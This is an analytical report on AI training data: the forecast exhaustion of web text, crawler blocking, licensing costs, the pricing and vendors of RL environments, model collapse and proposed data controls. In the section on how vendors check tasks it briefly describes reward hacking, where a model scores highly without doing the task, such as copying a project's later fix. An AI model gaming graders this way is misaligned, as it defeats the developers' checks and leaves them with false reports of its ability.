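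Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues were much more pessimistic in their first forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022). They predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, most likely in 2024. They estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from filtered web pages and half from edited material such as books and scientific papers. Developers did pass that estimate in early 2024, when Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, but they continued to train new models.

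Two findings explain the later date. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to train models better than edited collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Experiments also showed that models could read the same text several times with little loss, which added another factor of two to five:

10 trillion × 5 × (2 to 5) = 100 to 250 trillion tokens

The forecast moved by about four years because researchers learned to use existing text better, and another such finding could move it again. In 2022 the group itself said its assumption of no major gains in data efficiency was unrealistic.

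### How much compute the stock supports

The formula C ≈ 6ND converts a stock of text into a limit on compute. If a developer uses r tokens per parameter, the model has D ÷ r parameters, so C ≈ 6D² ÷ r. With 300 trillion tokens and the Chinchilla ratio of 20, the model would have 15 trillion parameters:

C = 6 × (1.5 × 10¹³) × (3 × 10¹⁴) = 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Developers often use more tokens per parameter than this because smaller models cost less to run. At 100 tokens per parameter, the same text supports only 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The paper's figures are about 5 × 10²⁸ and 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The first is nearly twice the result calculated above because it uses 400 trillion tokens, and compute rises with the square of the data.

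According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. The table extends that growth from Grok 4's release in July 2025. The last row uses DeepSeek-V3's ratio of training tokens to active parameters.

| Tokens per parameter | Compute that 300 trillion tokens support | Multiple of Grok 4 | When the largest run would get there |
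|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 54 | Around the start of 2028 |
| 100 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 11 | Around the start of 2027 |
| 400 | 1.35 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.7 | Early 2026 |

These dates are probably too early. Part of Grok 4's compute went into reinforcement learning (RL), which needs little web text, and RL's share has been growing. Using the lower estimate of the largest run at the end of 2026, which is based on Grok 3, would also make each date about nine months later. Still, the bottom row suggests that a developer training a very large model the way DeepSeek trained V3 could already be short of text.

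Progress would not stop as soon as developers had used all the text. They could keep the dataset fixed and make the model larger. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off. The resulting models would be expensive to run.

### What developers have disclosed

The largest well-documented language datasets in Epoch AI's list grew 2.4-fold between April 2024 and April 2025, the same rate as in the forecast. They went from 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024 to 18 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that September, then to 30 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025. If they kept growing 2.4-fold a year, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in the autumn of 2027, or around the end of 2026 at the 3.7-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI finds across language models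 generally.

Most models released later in 2025 used less text than Qwen3. Moonshot's Kimi K2 used 16 trillion tokens and Z.ai's GLM 4.5 used 23 trillion. Epoch AI, however, lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 150 trillion, half the estimated stock of human-written text. A smaller gpt-oss model released the same day is listed at 23 trillion, so the higher number may be an estimate derived from compute, and relying on it would be unwise.

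The list ends in August 2025, so it can't be used to check the forecast for 2026, the first year of its range. The counts are also imperfect because Llama 4's includes images and some developers mix in text written by other models. Even so, 36 trillion tokens is more than a third of the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens that Villalobos and colleagues considered usable, so the largest datasets could probably grow about threefold before developers have to repeat text.

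### Repeating the same text

The multiplier of three to five comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. In one comparison, a model that read 44 billion tokens four times had a prediction error only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted a formula for the amount of new text that would have the same effect:

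D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of extra passes after the first. Four passes are worth about 3.7 times the original text, and sixteen are worth about 10.5 times. No amount of repetition can make the text worth more than 16 times the original. The fivefold limit that Villalobos and colleagues chose takes fewer than six passes, so it is cautious by these results. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that mixing in computer code could double the effective amount of text, even for tests of only ordinary language.

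Later tests support the multiplier but also show that repetition can do harm. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated text with new text in small models. A token on the second pass was worth 87 to 102% as much as a new one. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a new one after about five passes for models with 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten for models with 300. At that average, five passes make the text worth three times the original and ten make it worth 5.5 times, close to the range in the forecast.

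About a quarter of their repeated runs, however, ended with a higher error than a single pass over the same text, which the 2023 formula does not allow. Larger models also did best with fewer passes over the same amount of text. With a billion distinct tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. A frontier developer that has already used the whole web is in a similar position, because its models keep growing while its text does not. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also finds a level of compute beyond which more repetition makes a model worse, and recommends larger models and fewer passes than Muennighoff and colleagues did. The disagreement matters because nobody has published such tests on a model near frontier size.

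Developers may also be able to get more out of each token by using more compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes a method that combines repeating the data, stronger safeguards against memorisation, and ensembles, in which several separately trained models make predictions together. The method matched ordinary training while using about a fifth as much data. But the experiment used 200 million tokens, less than a millionth of the estimated stock. If the result held at full scale, it would delay exhaustion of the stock by almost two years at the forecast's rate of growth.

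### Websites that refuse crawlers

Website owners can reduce the stock of training text by refusing access to crawlers, the programs that copy web pages. They usually do so in robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Compliance is voluntary. *terms.txt* (2026) describes robots.txt as a preference signal that websites now use as a substitute for licensing.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers covered about 5% of the tokens in major training collections by April 2024, up from almost none a year earlier. They covered more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted nearly 45% of tokens in some way. If that 45% applied to the whole stock and developers respected every restriction, the usable text would shrink from 300 trillion tokens to 165 trillion. At the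 forecast's rate of growth, developers would run out about eight months earlier, and the compute that the text could support would fall by 70%.

More sites have since blocked AI crawlers, mostly those whose text is most valuable. The table combines counts of sites that fully block OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, from *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) with counts of news sites that block at least one AI crawler, from *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025).

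| Websites | Date | Share that block |
|---|---|---|
| Top million | August–September 2025 | 10.6% |
| Top 100,000 | August–September 2025 | 13.4% |
| Top thousand | August–September 2025 | 25.2% |
| Reputable news sites | May 2025 | 60.0% |
| Misinformation sites | May 2025 | 9.1% |

A developer that obeys robots.txt files loses a modest share of all web text but a large share of reliable journalism. It keeps the copies it already has. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined a dataset built from Common Crawl, which obeys such files, and found 353,000 robots.txt files naming Common Crawl's crawler among the dataset's sites. The owners probably refused only after Common Crawl had copied their pages. Companies that collected text early therefore have an advantage over newcomers, though public archives reduce it.

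People are also writing less of some kinds of public text. New questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell from more than 200,000 a month to fewer than 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT's release, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026). Programmers now ask chatbots many of those questions, which the chatbot's developer can see but its competitors cannot.

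### Paying for text

Some owners now sell text they used to give away. Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026) values News Corp's licensing agreements at about $400 million and Reddit's at about $60 million a year. Using text without permission can cost more. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The average book in one widely used collection contains about 140,000 tokens, so a trillion tokens would cost about $21 billion at the settlement price.

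Judge William Alsup had ruled earlier in the same case that training on books Anthropic had bought and scanned was fair use and needed no licence. Other courts may disagree, but the ruling gives developers a reason to buy printed books. *AI companies are buying up old books to escape their own AI slop* (Toohey, 2026) describes a company, ISBNdb, that offers AI developers between 1,000 and a million books at a time. The company promotes books from before 2022 because no chatbot could have written them. A million books contain about 140 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of the estimated stock, so they can improve a dataset's quality but add little to its size.

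Paying people to write would not make up the shortage of training text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Developers have cheaper sources of new training material, such as text written by models and simulated tasks for reinforcement learning.

### Who gains when text runs out

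Public text is available to every developer, so running out of it could help developers behind the leaders catch up. Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones, but their published datasets are as large as any American developer's, apart from the doubtful gpt-oss figure. If the leaders had no new text to add, they would gain less from each further increase in compute, and their rivals would have more time to reach the same point.

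But a developer must pay for enough compute to train on all that text. At the 2024 rental price, a run of 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $7.4 billion, and one of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP about $37 billion. Falling prices will reduce these costs, but for now only a handful of companies could afford such runs, so the text could put only those companies on an equal footing. The methods for getting more from each token, such as larger models and ensembles, also favour developers with the most compute.

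Private data could widen the gap between those companies. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms together contain around 1,000 trillion tokens, and that messaging apps contain about as many. Most of the message text they counted is on Meta's apps, so Meta alone may have several times as much text as the usable public web. But Meta would face serious privacy and legal obstacles to training on private messages, and the average WhatsApp message in one sample had fewer than six words. They calculated that even if one developer could use every platform's data, this would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half.

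Owning a social network also does not seem to have been decisive so far. Meta and SpaceXAI each own one, but neither is among the three record-holders on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic is one of the three, although it has no social network or search engine.

Google has a more useful advantage, because websites depend on its search engine for visitors. The share of pages blocking its search crawler was stable from 2023 to 2025, while the share blocking GPTBot rose. Sites can refuse AI training by Google without blocking its search crawler, through a control called Google-Extended. In 2025, 8.9% of the top million sites did so, slightly fewer than blocked OpenAI or Anthropic. According to *terms.txt*, the internet company Cloudflare says small sites must choose between allowing AI training and becoming harder to find. Google also probably holds a much fuller copy of the web than Common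 Crawl does, according to Educating Silicon.

Developers with many users have another source of text in the messages those users write, and it grows with their business. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year, in response to users' requests and corrections. These messages show what users want and where the models fail, and Villalobos and colleagues list them as a possible source of training data. No developer has published how much training on them improves a model, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

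Licensing costs also favour the companies with the most money. Some news sites that block AI crawlers make an exception for a developer that has paid them, which gives it access to public text that blocked developers can't crawl. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement equals about two weeks of its compute spending in late 2026, but three-quarters of the $2 billion that Thinking Machines Lab raised in 2025. A company that can spend $7 billion on a training run can also afford to license text, so copyright costs mostly exclude developers that already can't afford frontier compute.

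## What new training data costs and who sells it

Developers copied most of their pretraining text from the web for free. For the later stages of training, they need material that is rare on the web, such as tasks whose answers can be reliably scored, and they pay people to make it. If this data is expensive enough, it could keep newcomers from reaching the frontier. If only a few companies sell it, they could refuse to supply a developer, as a chip manufacturer can.

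### The price of writing a training set

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what developers would have paid if people had written their training text to order. They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

$3.85 ÷ (30 × 60) ≈ $0.0021 per word

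DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens are roughly 11 trillion words, which would cost about $24 billion at this rate. Kandpal and Raffel estimate that this dataset would cost 6,000 times as much as the training run, and that the ratio for GPT-4 is 300. The ratio was between 10 and 1,000 for most of the 64 models they studied, which were released between 2016 and 2024.

The paper's figures are deliberately low. Its rate values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but the publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing. The price per book in Anthropic's copyright settlement works out to nearly 3 cents a word, 13 times the paper's rate.

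Few developers could have paid for their training data even at the low price. Kandpal and Raffel compared ten organisations' dataset costs with their yearly revenue. The data would have cost more than a tenth of revenue for eight of them, and more than their entire revenue for three. Developers' revenue has since grown a great deal. The estimate is also hypothetical, because a developer that had to pay for every word would license existing text or train on less text. Still, the estimate suggests that a court or legislature that required payment for text could reduce the number of developers more than the data market does now.

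### Demonstrations, tasks and environments

Developers now buy much smaller amounts of more specialised data. An expert demonstration is a worked example for the model to imitate, such as a contract that a lawyer has corrected, with the reasons for each change. A graded task is a problem for the model to solve on its own, with a way to score its solution. An RL environment is the simulated setting where the model attempts such tasks.

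Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI developers for an Epoch AI newsletter that gives its authors' own views. They define an environment by the actions a model can take and the files, software and data those actions affect. Each task adds a prompt and a grader. In a copy of a spreadsheet program, for example, the prompt might ask for a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the model's table with a correct one. A single copy of a program can support hundreds of tasks. Coding environments often contain only one task, in which the model must repair a fault in a software project so that a set of failing tests passes.

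Tests can grade code and arithmetic, but work such as a legal memo needs a rubric, a list of criteria written by professionals, and another model usually scores the answer against it. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes doctors, lawyers and finance specialists who design tasks, write reference solutions and sometimes grade the attempts themselves. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that the data company Mercor hired 256 professionals for one set of evaluations, and that each spent five to ten days building simulated firms with internal files and working software.

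### How vendors check a task

The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. A model asked to repair a program might look through the project's later history and copy the programmers' own fix. The builder has to close such gaps one at a time, and one founder said this takes many rounds.

A task must also have the right difficulty. RL compares several attempts at the same task, so a task that the model always or never solves teaches it nothing. Buyers generally want the model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time. With a 2% success rate, the chance that 64 attempts include at least one success is:

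1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73%

At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to about 6%, and nearly all the compute spent on the task is wasted. Developers may drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Tasks therefore lose value as models improve, and vendors have to keep producing harder ones.

Interviewees named quality control as the main bottleneck. One founder said experts are fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work is hard, partly because contractors may submit a chatbot's answers as their own. Buyers can make quality problems worse. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a contractor whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that took longer. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) reports that a 5 million yuan order in China passed through several layers of subcontractors until the price was 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The supplier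 did the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest.

Careless data can waste money, and Auriel's *bad envs*, which draws on years of building commercial models, argues that broken environments also make models worse. Faults can persist for a long time. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding problems, after it found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited. Large Chinese developers now train a model with and without a supplier's data, compare the results, and blacklist suppliers whose data does not help.

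### Prices

| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Contract with one vendor | Often six or seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price | Barber and Denain |

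Only one interviewee gave the price for the copy of Slack, and only two founders gave the premium for exclusive rights. Chinese prices offer some independent support for the cost of a task. Huxiu reports 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for a record of a real user's behaviour and about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,500) for a complete record of complex work.

Buyers pay for exclusive rights so that competitors can't train on the same data. The seller needs a high price because it gives up further sales of that data, which would cost it almost nothing. Inc. Russia, citing a TechCrunch report, puts the vendor Micro1's gross margin at 80 to 90% on data it can sell to several customers. Non-exclusive sales also help newcomers, who can buy a copy for a quarter or a fifth of the exclusive price.

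Stolen training data may cost even less. In March 2026, hackers claimed to have taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, and someone then offered the data for sale, allegedly for $1 million. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, notes that Mercor pays its contractors more than that every day, although it is unclear how much of the stolen material was training data.

### Why expensive compute justifies expensive tasks

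Buying a task is only part of what it costs to use. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the rest. They work at Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments and so gains if developers pay more for them. They assumed that a model would generate 500,000 tokens in each attempt and make 64 attempts, and they valued the tokens at $15 per million, the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4's output:

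500,000 × 64 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480 per task per run

If a developer uses the task in five research and production runs, the total cost would be $2,400, based on a forecast for about a year ahead. In August 2025, an attempt took around 100,000 tokens, which works out to $96 a run, or $480 over five runs.

The $15 is the revenue a developer gives up by training on chips that could have served customers. This figure applies only if customers would have used those chips. A developer with spare capacity would pay much less, because the price to customers includes a profit margin.

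When compute is expensive, it is worth paying more for tasks that are more likely to be useful, because the developer spends the same compute on a task whether or not it turns out to be useful. In a hypothetical example, a $1,000 task with a 90% chance of being useful can be a better purchase than a $100 task with a 50% chance if the compute spent on each is expensive enough.

| Compute per task | Cost per useful cheap task | Cost per useful better task |
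|---|---|---|
| $100 | $400 | $1,222 |
| $2,400 | $5,000 | $3,778 |

A developer that spends $100 of compute on each task should buy the cheap tasks, but one that spends $2,400 pays less per useful task by buying the better ones, even though they are ten times the price. This argument is weaker if the developer tests each task with a few attempts before committing more compute, since many faults would show up early.

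Erdil and colleagues predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Barber and Denain later reported a range of prices mostly below that. Erdil and colleagues' argument supports paying for quality, but how much to pay depends on how much better the expensive tasks are, and Mechanize has not published measurements that would establish this.

### Who sells the data

Mercor, which began as a recruitment company, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to a financial document seen by The Information and summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91% of that revenue came from companies that develop AI models. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so revenue greatly overstates what data companies keep.

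Estimates for the other American vendors cover different periods, and most come from Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Sacra's *From Annotation To Expert Infrastructure* gives estimates for Scale AI, Handshake, Turing and AfterQuery, its *Mercor versus Scale and Surge* gives one for Surge AI, and its *Labor and Distribution Edge over Fleet* gives one for Fleet. Futurum's *Mercor’s Acquisition of Deeptune* gives a lower figure for Scale AI than Sacra does.

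| Company | Estimated yearly revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion | Annualised, June 2026 |
| Scale AI | $1.5 billion, or $1.13 billion | 2024, or mid-2026 report |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 |
| Handshake | $1.1 billion | Annualised, April 2026 |
| Micro1 | $500 million | Annualised, mid-2026 |
| Turing | $300 million | Date not given |
| AfterQuery | $100 million | Annualised, April 2026 |
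| Fleet | $60 million | Annualised, April 2026 |

Dagher claims that four US companies hold more than 75% of this market. He attributes the figure to "one industry count" but names neither the count nor the four companies, and the original does not seem to be public. The estimates in the table allow a rough check. With the lower figure for Scale AI, the four largest vendors earn about $5.4 billion:

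$5.4 billion ÷ $6.4 billion ≈ 85% of the eight vendors' revenue

$5.4 billion ÷ $9.3 billion ≈ 58% of all outside spending on data for AI in 2026

The $9.3 billion comes from Slator's *An Inside Look at the USD 9 Billion Market*, which also counts managed services and specialised platforms. Futurum uses a still wider definition, since it gives Scale AI only 7.6% of the market, which implies a total of about $15 billion. The four would have about 36% of that. The claim is plausible for American companies that sell expert-made data to AI developers, but false for broader definitions. An argument about chokepoints should not rely much on it until someone publishes the count behind it.

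Even if a few vendors earned most of the revenue, developers would not necessarily depend on any one of them. Scale AI was among the largest vendors until Meta bought a big stake in 2025. Other developers then mostly stopped using Scale because they did not want Meta to learn what data they were buying. They moved their orders to Surge, Mercor and others, and progress at the frontier did not visibly slow. Losing a leading chip manufacturer would have a larger effect.

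Developers also buy from many vendors. AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026), a talk by the data consultant Sean Cai, describes AI companies that work with 20 to 30 vendors because they doubt that any one vendor can increase output without losing quality. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell environments, most with fewer than 20 employees. They report that Anthropic buys from over a dozen and often becomes a new vendor's first customer, which encourages competition and lowers prices. OpenAI buys from fewer vendors but spends more overall, and it is building its own team to replace some of them.

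Dagher argues that the leading vendors' experience is hard to replace, and the difficulty of quality control partly supports this. Such vendors can delay a developer by refusing to serve it, or leave it with worse data. But the developer can hire experts itself, whereas no developer can build its own chip factory.

### Data made by models

Models can do much of a vendor's work. Kourabi and Patel give the example of SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks. Its builders started with about 450,000 pull requests, changes that programmers proposed to software projects, and selected those that fixed a clearly described problem and included tests. A language model then worked out how to install each project, and software ran the tests before and after each fix. The builders kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, every failing test passed after it, and nothing else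 stopped working. That left 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the original pull requests.

Another project, SWE-smith, creates new faults instead of looking for existing ones. A model or a simple program damages working code, for instance by removing a loop, and the project keeps the result if at least one test now fails. This can produce many faults from a single codebase. Kourabi and Patel think frontier developers combine both methods, and report that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Buying that many tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost $5 million to $49 million.

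The solutions can be synthetic too. A developer has a model attempt each task many times, keeps the attempts that pass the grader, and uses them as worked examples in later training. Each of these methods works even if the model is wrong most of the time, as long as the check is reliable.

Few professions can check work as easily as programmers can with a unit test. Cai proposes judging whether a kind of work suits this approach by asking whether it divides into steps that someone can check, whether experts agree on what is correct, and whether ordinary work keeps producing new checked examples. Coding does well on all three. Law and medicine do worse, and much of the evidence of how lawyers and doctors work stays inside firms and hospitals. Models can write rubrics for these fields, but Kourabi and Patel found that developers still mainly used human-written ones.

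### Model collapse

A common objection to synthetic data is that models trained on other models' output get steadily worse, which researchers call model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes fine-tuning a small language model on Wikipedia text, then training each new version on text generated by the previous one. Later versions were less accurate and produced more nonsense.

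When a model trains on another model's output, rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions an obscure fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates a thousand new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a model trained only on the new documents cannot learn the fact. It also copies mistakes that the first model introduced.

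This result depends on throwing the human text away. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in each round, the decline was much smaller. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data in each round with adding to it. In linear regression, a simple statistical model that allows an exact analysis, an initial error of E grows to nE after n rounds of replacement. If each round's data joins everything from before, the error stays below a fixed limit:

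E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < 1.65E

Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its mistakes matter less. Experiments with small language models and image models showed the same difference. Developers keep their old datasets, so the replacement experiment doesn't match their practice. Keeping old data limits the damage from synthetic text, but neither study shows that ordinary synthetic text can improve a frontier model as much as new human text would.

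The objection applies less to graded data, because the grader supplies information that the model lacked. A test that runs a program, for example, shows whether it works, regardless of what the model predicted. This benefit depends on the quality of the grader. If the tests accept bad solutions, the model learns to produce them, and generating more data spreads the fault.

### Can newcomers afford the data?

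Data still costs much less than compute. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. At the company's late 2026 rate of spending, that would pay for about nine days of compute. Slator's figure of $9.3 billion for the whole data market is slightly less than Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. In his talk, Cai put data spending at $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each leading developer. He did not explain what this included, and the figure is hard to reconcile with the vendors' revenue.

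A single task can cost nearly as much as the compute used to train on it, but developers use only a small part of their compute for RL on purchased tasks.

A newcomer could buy 50,000 tasks at $1,000 each, a hundred copies of websites and ten detailed copies of complex products for about $55 million. That is under 3% of the $2 billion that Thinking Machines Lab raised in 2025. Using every task in five runs would cost another $120 million in compute, by Mechanize's estimate. These prices do not keep a well-funded company out, but future prices could. Inc. Russia reports that some researchers think data spending may eventually match compute spending.

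Access to real work may be a larger obstacle than price. Google owns widely used office software and can see how people work in it, although privacy rules and internal politics limit how it can use that knowledge. Smaller companies can have this kind of access too. Kourabi and Patel say that user data let the coding companies Cursor and Windsurf train their own competitive models on far smaller budgets.

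For tasks with reliable automatic graders, synthetic data largely turns the shortage of data into a demand for compute. If a model uses 500,000 tokens to write and test one candidate task, and 5% of candidates survive, a usable task costs:

500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 ÷ 0.05 = $150

This illustration assumes a token count, but the resulting cost is below the usual market price and would fall with the price of compute. Vendors are also relying more on models. Dagher reports that Mercor now spends more on tokens than on its employees, though this probably leaves out its contractors. A newcomer can also generate its tasks with a strong model that someone else trained. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* suggests that developers may eventually do this with GPT-6 Astra instead of buying environments.

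More compute helps much less when the answer has to come from an expert or a laboratory. A developer can cheaply run a coding task 64 times, but Kourabi and Patel note that one biological experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours. Developers need laboratories and staff as well as chips to produce that kind of data.

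## Whether the supply of data can be controlled

Developers can replace any one data vendor, so no single vendor can block a frontier model by refusing to sell. Governments could still use the data supply chain to learn what developers are training for, or to make training more expensive for some of them. Proposals range from hidden markers in sensitive files to a ban on American vendors selling to leading Chinese developers.

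### Controls from producer to developer

Hausenloy and colleagues recommend five controls, which would place duties mainly on data producers, data vendors and the developers that train on the data.

| Control | Who acts | What it can detect or prevent | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary tokens | Producers | Training on marked data | Deleting the marker or rewriting the text |
| Filtering | Developers | Harmful material in a training set | A developer that wants the material |
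| Reporting | Developers above a threshold, and vendors | The contents of datasets | Incomplete or false reports |
| Dataset security | Developers and vendors | Theft of data and of the methods for generating it | Insiders, and any copy already taken |
| Customer checks | Vendors | Who buys certain datasets | Front companies, resale, data made in-house |

A canary token is a unique marker, such as a random string, that a producer adds to its files. Suppose a laboratory puts a string of 32 hexadecimal digits in its files on dangerous viruses, and an investigator later gives a model the first eight. A model that was not trained on the string has about a 1 in 10²⁹ chance of producing the other 24, so a model that completes it was almost certainly trained on the files or a copy. But a model that fails the test may also have been trained on them, because the developer could have deleted the string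 or the model may not have memorised it. The investigator also has to know that the model exists and be able to query it.

Even an accurate filter can remove many harmless documents and miss some dangerous ones. If one in 100,000 documents in a collection of a billion is dangerous, a filter that catches 99% of the dangerous ones but also removes 1% of the rest would remove about 10 million harmless documents and miss 100 dangerous ones. Many of the harmless documents would probably be from the same sciences as the dangerous ones. People also disagree about what counts as harmful. Hausenloy and colleagues note that a model may need to see racist text to learn to recognise it. They also warn that a model without safeguards could generate dangerous training data, which an unregulated developer could then pass to others.

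Aggregators are a weak place to apply these controls. Common Crawl could filter its archive, but many developers already have older copies. Google, Meta and Microsoft collect data and also train models, so they would be checking themselves.

Reporting works better if an evaluator can compare a developer's report with other records. For example, if a developer reports training a model with 40 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the formula C ≈ 6ND gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If its cloud provider billed it for 10²⁶ FLOP, the evaluator can ask what the rest was for. The developer may have used it for experiments or reinforcement learning (RL), so the difference alone does not prove that the developer hid a dataset. Vendors' sales records would provide another check, but only for data that the developer bought.

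The March 2026 theft from Mercor shows the limits of dataset security. According to Kannegieter, the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have source code and video interviews with experts, among other files. 茄子 reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July. The risk of losing customers gives vendors a commercial reason to protect their data, but it does not help them recover stolen copies.

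### What disclosure laws have produced

The European Union and California already require developers to disclose some information about their training data. Campaigners wanted these disclosures to work like nutrition labels on food, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). But the leading developers have revealed little.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data using the European Commission's template. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reviewed five published summaries. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, while Microsoft's summary for Phi failed. The study found no summaries from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. The study's website,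 AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 46 models without a summary.

Google published a short description of the training data for Gemini 3 Pro, which Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes. One category in the description is data that Google "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations", which could cover almost anything. Open Future also criticises the template for accepting broad ranges instead of precise figures.

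The Commission could not fine providers until August 2026, so developers risked little by waiting. The March finding may no longer hold. The AI Accountability Lab links to a Euractiv article of 7 August about a dispute over "half-hearted" disclosures, which suggests some large developers had published something by then. Enforcement may be politically difficult, since strict action against American companies would increase tensions with the United States, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*.

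California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" covering 12 kinds of information, including the sources or owners of their datasets (Goodwin, *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, 2026). According to PYMNTS, the first statements from OpenAI and Anthropic contained broad descriptions without details of particular datasets. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech (Sokhansanj, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026).

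These laws would be a poor way to find frontier developers even if everyone complied. They also apply to many small developers, and a company training a model in secret would not publish a summary. So far, small open projects have given the most detail, but regulators need it from the largest companies.

### The $500 million estimate

The widely repeated claim that six Chinese developers spend $500 million a year with American data vendors comes from a Forbes investigation of 5 August 2026. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, two data-labelling entrepreneurs gave Forbes the figure, based on market-size estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure is therefore a second-hand industry estimate, and nobody has published a total taken from contracts. Dagher writes "over $500 million", but other accounts of the Forbes article say "roughly" or "about". EconoTimes' *Reports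 Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) says the figure covers data labelling in general, with no separate estimate for RL environments.

There is better evidence that the sales take place. *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, in Forbes's Bosnian edition, describes documents that show Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing working with large Chinese technology groups, and names Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance among the customers. ChinaTalk found at least nine American vendors selling to Chinese developers and saw data showing that Mercor had sold coding environments to Alibaba.

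The figures for individual vendors account for only a small part of the total. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) reports that AfterQuery earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers, and that they provided about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter. At Mercor's annualised revenue of $2 billion, 2% is $40 million:

$500 million − $50 million − $40 million = $410 million

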